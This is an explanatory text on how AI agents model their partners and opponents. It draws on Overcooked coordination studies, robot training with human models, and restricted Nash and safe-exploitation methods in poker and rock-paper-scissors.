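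### Cooking with an unfamiliar partner

Carroll and colleagues tested the cooperative case with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, then earn 20 points for carrying the soup to a counter. Each game lasts 400 steps. The five kitchen layouts include a cramped one where the cooks easily collide and one where neither cook can make a soup alone.

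They trained three main kinds of agent:

- A self-play agent practised with copies of itself.
- A population agent practised with two other learning agents as well as itself.
- A human-model agent practised with a network that imitated people, in most layouts after a period of self-play.

The researchers had about 16 recorded games between people in each layout. They split these recordings in two and trained a separate imitator on each half. One imitator was the practice partner, and the other stood in for a person in the tests.

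The self-play and population agents scored very well with agents like themselves but far worse with the stand-in. They struggled to match even an imitator that doesn't try to maximise the score. The human-model agent did much better than either. An agent trained with the stand-in itself did better still, and the gap between these two shows how much the imperfect model lowered the score.

The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five layouts with one kind of agent. The human-model agent earned more than both other agents in three layouts and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and below 0.01 against population training), though smaller than in simulation. The researchers suggest that real people learned to work around the agents' habits, which the stand-in could not.

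The result also depends somewhat on which games are counted. The researchers discarded 41 of about 300 games, some because they were incomplete and many because the person got in the agent's way instead of cooking. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The self-play agents failed because they had learned a single way to share the work. In one kitchen with two pots, they used only the top pot and waited there for the person to collect the soup while the person was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually expected everyone to walk in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

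These agents were also overconfident. When the researchers used each agent's policy to predict what people had done in the study, the self-play and population policies were most often confidently wrong. The researchers had to raise very low probabilities to 0.1% to calculate the scores.

A further experiment shows that even a fairly good model can lead to failure when its predictions are too certain. In two of the layouts, a planner searched for the best actions given a model of its partner. It did well with an exact model of the stand-in. When it used the other imitator as its model, the two players often got stuck in loops and scored little or nothing for the rest of the game. To save computing time, the researchers had made both imitators always choose their most likely action, so the planner gave one action a probability of 100% at every step. Both imitators came from the same pool of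 players and the same learning method, but small differences between them were enough to cause the loops.

### Is the most human-like model the best practice partner?

Better imitators still miss some of what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how pairs of imitators and pairs of people divided the cooking and the deliveries in three of the Overcooked kitchens. The imitators did not cover the full range of ways people played, so an agent that does well with them may still fail with some people.

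Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, asked whether the most human-like model of a person is the best one for training a robot. They built eight models of highway drivers and six of a person handing over an object, mostly from recordings of people. They trained a simulated robot three times with each model, then tested every trained robot against a second set of models, built in the same ways from recordings of other people.

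The researchers also scored each model on common measures of similarity to human behaviour, and checked whether the best-scoring model on each measure was a good practice partner. They report the result as regret, which is 0 if the best-scoring model produced the best robot and 1 if it produced the worst.

No measure worked reliably. One measure averaged the differences between a model and real people on features such as speed and acceleration. It had a regret of 0 for driving but 1 for handovers. The handover model that scored best on this measure reproduces movement shapes learned from people. It also scored well on other measures, and its movements looked more natural than most, but the robot trained with it had the lowest average reward of the six. This may be partly because the model doesn't respond to the robot's hand. However, a simpler handover model that also doesn't respond to the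 robot, and just moves the hand along part of an ellipse, had a regret of only 0.07.

In driving, robots learned best by practising with a simple neural network that imitated drivers and had a crash rate of 63%. Three models based on traffic-engineering rules were worse practice partners, although they looked much more natural and had crash rates below 0.1%. The researchers suggest that erratic drivers may teach a robot to cope with difficult situations. However, drivers that accelerated and steered at random had crash rates above 90% and produced poor robots, so difficulty alone was not enough.

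Averaging the rewards across all the kinds of driver in the test probably favours erratic practice partners. Five of the eight kinds had crash rates above 40%, so a robot needed to handle crash-prone drivers to get a high average. Looking at one kind of driver at a time avoids this problem. Against one of the natural-looking driver models, the robot that had practised with the same kind of driver earned an average reward of 26.9, and robots that had practised with five other kinds earned more. Practising with the right model is therefore not always best, at least with a limited amount of training. All the people in these tests were simulated, so the study doesn't show which model would best prepare a robot for real people.

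### A biased player of rock-paper-scissors

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins what the other loses, a program can protect itself without a model of its opponent. A Nash equilibrium strategy guarantees it a minimum average result against anyone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each move at random a third of the time, which breaks even on average whatever the opponent does. But this strategy breaks even against an opponent with an obvious weakness too, so designers are tempted to depart from it.

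Suppose an agent's model predicts that its opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the model is right, always playing paper earns the agent an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. If the opponent switches to always playing scissors, the agent loses 1 every round.

A more careful player could shift a little probability from scissors to paper and play

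(rock, paper, scissors) = (1/3, 1/3 + ε, 1/3 − ε)

Under the model, paper earns an average of 0.25 a round, scissors loses 0.25 and rock breaks even, so this strategy gains ε/2 a round. An opponent who always plays paper or always plays scissors wins only ε a round from it on average. With ε = 0.1, the player gains 0.05 a round if the model is right and can lose up to 0.1 a round if it is wrong.

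| Strategy (rock, paper, scissors) | Gain if the model is right | Loss against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3, 0.43, 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The third strategy gets two-thirds of the possible gain for one-third of the risk. A player could also reduce the risk by tossing a weighted coin each round to choose between paper and the equilibrium strategy, but a coin that picked paper a third of the time would gain only 0.08 for the same risk of 0.33. The third strategy gains more for the same risk because it includes some rock, which beats scissors, the move that beats paper.

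The loss against the worst opponent, measured relative to the equilibrium result, is the strategy's exploitability.

### Restricted Nash response

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) gives a practical way to calculate such compromises in large games. It changes the game so that the opponent must follow the model with probability p and may otherwise play however it likes. The program's equilibrium strategy in this changed game is called a restricted Nash response. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) explains that the game in effect begins with a coin toss that decides whether the opponent must follow the model, and only the opponent sees the result.

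In the rock-paper-scissors example, the response depends on p as follows:

- Below p = 2/3, it is the ordinary equilibrium. At p = 0.6, for instance, the model makes the opponent play rock in 30% of rounds. The opponent can choose its free moves so that each move comes up a third of the time overall, which leaves no weakness to exploit.
- Between 2/3 and 8/9, it is (1/3, 2/3, 0).
- Above 8/9, it is to play paper every time.

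Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy earns more against the model than a restricted Nash response unless it is also more exploitable. The designer therefore only has to choose p. The trade-off changes more smoothly in poker than in this small game because poker has so many possible strategies, and the researchers found that giving up a small amount of winnings against the model could greatly reduce exploitability.

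They tested the method in two-player limit Texas Hold'em, which has about 10^18 game states. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand; a player who always folds loses 750. For each of seven poker programs, they built a model, typically from 5 million observed hands. They then calculated a best response to the model and a restricted Nash response whose exploitability was about 100. Each response played against all seven programs and an eighth that approximates the equilibrium. The table shows results for four of the seven modelled programs.

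| Target | Best response against its target | Best response against the others | Restricted response against its target | Restricted response against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 |

The best responses beat the programs they were designed for but lost to almost all others. A60 is so weak that the equilibrium program beats it by 93, yet all six best responses designed for other programs lost to it. Even a small error in the model reduced winnings. The same method produced S1239 and S1399, which differ only in how long the method ran, but the best response to S1399 won about 30% less from S1239 than the best response to S1239 did.

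The restricted responses lost far less when they met the wrong opponent, but they were not free insurance. The equilibrium program averaged between 51 and 59 against the same sets of other opponents, more than any of the restricted responses in the table. Whether a response is worth using depends on how likely the program is to meet its target. For PsOpti4, the restricted response beats the equilibrium strategy on average if the chance of meeting PsOpti4 is above about 31%, and the best response only if it is above about 69%. (This assumes that the other opponents are equally likely.)

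A program can also keep several responses and learn during a match which one works. Johanson and colleagues gave one program four best responses and gave another program four restricted responses. They tested both against two competition programs that neither had a model of. The program with restricted responses won more than the equilibrium program did, and the one with best responses did poorly.

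### Trusting the model where there is data

Restricted Nash response uses the same p in every situation, although a model learned from observation is much more accurate in some situations than others. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) tested the method against a near-equilibrium poker program similar to one called Orange. As p rose, the responses won more against the model of the program but eventually did worse against the program itself. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, a higher p made the responses both easier to exploit and worse at exploiting the program.

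Even a million recorded games of the poker program Orange playing against itself were useless for modelling it. Orange never reached many situations in those games, and for these the model predicted by default that it would call. The researchers got better models by having Orange play a program that never folds and otherwise calls or raises at random, which forced Orange into more varied situations. Recordings of ordinary driving leave similar gaps, because drivers rarely face the situations that a robot's unusual plan might create.

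Johanson and Bowling's solution, data-biased response, gives each situation its own p, based on the number n of times the program has seen the opponent act there. One version is

p = P_max × n ÷ (s + n)

P_max is the highest trust allowed, and s sets how quickly trust grows. With P_max = 1 and s = 1, p is 0 in a situation the program has never observed, 0.5 after one observation and 0.9 after nine. Where p is 0, the program prepares for the worst possible play.

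This method stopped the overfitting, even with P_max at 1, and produced useful responses from the self-play recordings. With only 100 or 1,000 observed games, it won very little extra, but it became only slightly more exploitable as long as P_max was below 1. Another version, which set p to 0 before any observation and to P_max after a single one, still overfitted. The original problem therefore came from unreliable estimates based on a few observations as well as from the assumption about unseen situations.

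The number of observations reliably indicates how much to trust a model of an opponent only if the opponent keeps playing the same way. If the opponent changed strategy after a thousand observations, p would be near 1 even though the model was now wrong.

### Learning during the match

Ganzfried and Sandholm built a poker program that starts with no data on its opponent (*Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, 2011). It plays an approximate equilibrium for the first 1,000 of 3,000 hands, then models the opponent as the equilibrium strategy adjusted to fit the opponent's observed play. It plays a best response to that model and updates the model and the response every 50 hands.

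The researchers chose weak opponents, against which they expected modelling to help most. Against Tommybot, from the 2009 computer poker competition, the modelling program won 1.054 small bets per hand, compared with 0.552 for the equilibrium program. Against two entrants from 2008, it won 1.156 compared with 0.665, and 0.807 compared with 0.636.

But against a program that raises on every turn, its win rate fell for several hundred hands after it began exploiting its opponent. In hand 1,006, it held very weak cards at the end of a long series of raises. The equilibrium strategy had rarely raised in that situation, so the program had few observations of how the opponent would respond. Its model assumed that the opponent would fold weak hands, as an equilibrium player would, so it bluffed with a raise. The opponent raised again, and the program lost a large pot. It eventually learned from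 such losses, but a car that relied on the same kind of guess might not get the chance to learn from a mistake.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

An opponent can also feed a learning program false evidence by playing badly for a while, then exploiting the program's response. Ganzfried and Sandholm call this the "get-taught-and-exploited" problem. They point out that risking only past winnings does not solve it, because those winnings may have been luck. A player who is 50 dollars ahead after 50 rounds may have been facing an equilibrium opponent, in which case risking that money would make the player's expected total negative.

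The same paper claimed that no player can exploit an opponent by departing from equilibrium and still guarantee the equilibrium result. Ganzfried and Sandholm later disproved their own claim in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015). According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), they showed that a player can safely risk "gifts", which are losses the opponent takes by making real mistakes.

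Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy. Suppose the game has a fourth move that loses to the other three. An opponent who plays it against the equilibrium strategy gives the program 1 point, whichever move the program made. The program can then risk that point by playing paper with certainty for one round. If the opponent plays scissors, the program loses the point and returns to the equilibrium strategy. Winning an ordinary round doesn't increase the amount the program can risk, because that win was luck.

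These algorithms need an exact equilibrium, which nobody can calculate for the largest poker games. Jeary and Turrini therefore guarantee only that the program will do no worse on average than its starting strategy does in the worst case.

Another difficulty is that players who fold do not show their cards. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) gives an example in a miniature poker game, where two opponents who fold different cards can leave identical public records even though the best safe response to each may differ. The paper also found that such cases are unusual, and that nearly all the value of exploiting a weak opponent comes from publicly visible mistakes.

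### Opponents who set out to mislead

A fixed policy is especially vulnerable to an opponent who can practise against it. PsOpti4 was half of the program that won the 2006 computer poker competition, and a commercial poker product included a copy, so anyone could buy it and look for weaknesses. The highest known win rate against it had been 75 thousandths of a small bet per hand. Johanson and colleagues' best response won 137 thousandths, almost four times as much as the equilibrium program won against PsOpti4.

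A player may take a long time to notice that it is losing. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 6,000 on this scale, so a player losing 137 a hand would need about 7,400 hands to be 95% sure that the losses were more than bad luck. This weakens a defence suggested by Ganzfried and Sandholm, to stop exploiting an opponent when the win rate falls below a threshold, whereas staying close to equilibrium limits the loss from the start.

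A program trained to beat one policy is usually easy for other opponents to beat. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) presents a method for calculating responses during play, even in very large games. Its best response did better against the poker program SlumBot than two earlier methods, but the paper calls such responses "extremely brittle". The paper also offers a version based on restricted Nash response for use against unknown opponents. According to *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024), most methods either protect against deceptive opponents or cope well with inaccurate models, but not both.

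A vehicle's movements could mislead another car's trajectory predictor. In Guo and Su's test of their error detector, described earlier, the forecast error more than doubled when recorded paths were shifted by about half a metre. A driver who followed such a path could make a self-driving car brake for no reason or move into a space that was not free. The test does not show how easily someone could do this in real traffic, or how many of the larger errors would change the car's plan.

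Their detector could serve as a defence, but it raised many false alarms. Smoothing the measured path before forecasting would remove some misleading movements but delay the response to a real swerve.

A patient driver could also mislead a car that adjusts its confidence during operation. The driver would drive predictably until the car became more confident in its model and reduced its safety margin, then brake hard. This would not work against a worst-case monitor, but such a monitor makes the car keep a larger gap all the time.

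People may test a machine's limits without meaning any harm. Carroll and colleagues suspect that their uncooperative participants, who knew they were playing with AI agents, were trying to find out where the agents would fail.

### Why these hedges may fail with partners

Restricted Nash response and safe exploitation both fall back on a strategy that limits the damage an opponent could do. This is sensible in a zero-sum game, where the opponent gains from the program's losses, but it can prevent cooperation with a partner.

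Suppose a robot and a person meet in a corridor. They pass if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, and otherwise they block each other. An opponent who learned that the robot always keeps right could block it every time. If the robot instead chooses a side at random, it passes half the time on average whatever the person does, and no other strategy guarantees more. But randomness also prevents a partner from learning the robot's habits. A person who regularly meets a robot that always keeps right soon learns to keep right too, whereas a person who meets the random robot every day will still pass it only half the time.

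An equilibrium strategy is also a less reliable default with partners than with opponents. As Johanson and colleagues note, equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so a player can pick one without knowing which one the opponent has picked. In the corridor, it is an equilibrium for both to keep right or for both to keep left, but if the robot follows one and the person follows the other, they block each other. The self-play agents in the ring-shaped kitchen had a similar problem when they had settled on one direction and then met people who walked in both.

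A limit on worst-case losses can greatly reduce the expected score even when coordination is simple. Suppose a robot cook can earn 2 points by working alone. If it passes an onion to a person, the team earns 8 points if the person uses it and nothing otherwise. Under the robot's model, the person uses the onion 80% of the time, so passing is worth 6.4 points on average. If the designer requires an average of at least 1.5 points even with the worst possible partner, the robot can pass the onion at most a quarter of the time, and its expected score falls to 3.1. The rule protects against a person who never uses the onion, but passing would be the better choice as long as the person used it more than 25% of the time.

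If the robot's calculation assumed a perfect partner instead of an enemy, the robot would make the opposite error. It would count on the person to respond in the best possible way to whatever it did, and that assumption failed in Overcooked.

Damer and Gini propose a method for games in which the players' interests partly overlap. It weights the prediction of the other player's behaviour by the program's confidence in it, allows for the other player responding in their own best interest, and separately limits the worst-case loss. In a zero-sum game, self-interested responses and worst-case losses wouldn't need separate treatment, because the opponent's best response is also the worst one for the program.

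Carroll and colleagues suggest training an agent with many human models that together cover what people do, even if no single model is accurate. The agent would then work out during the game which model fits its partner best. They also propose recording people playing with the current agent and retraining the human model on those games, because people behave differently with an agent than with each other. Unlike an equilibrium strategy, which guarantees a minimum score against any opponent, neither method guarantees one with a partner unlike any of the models.
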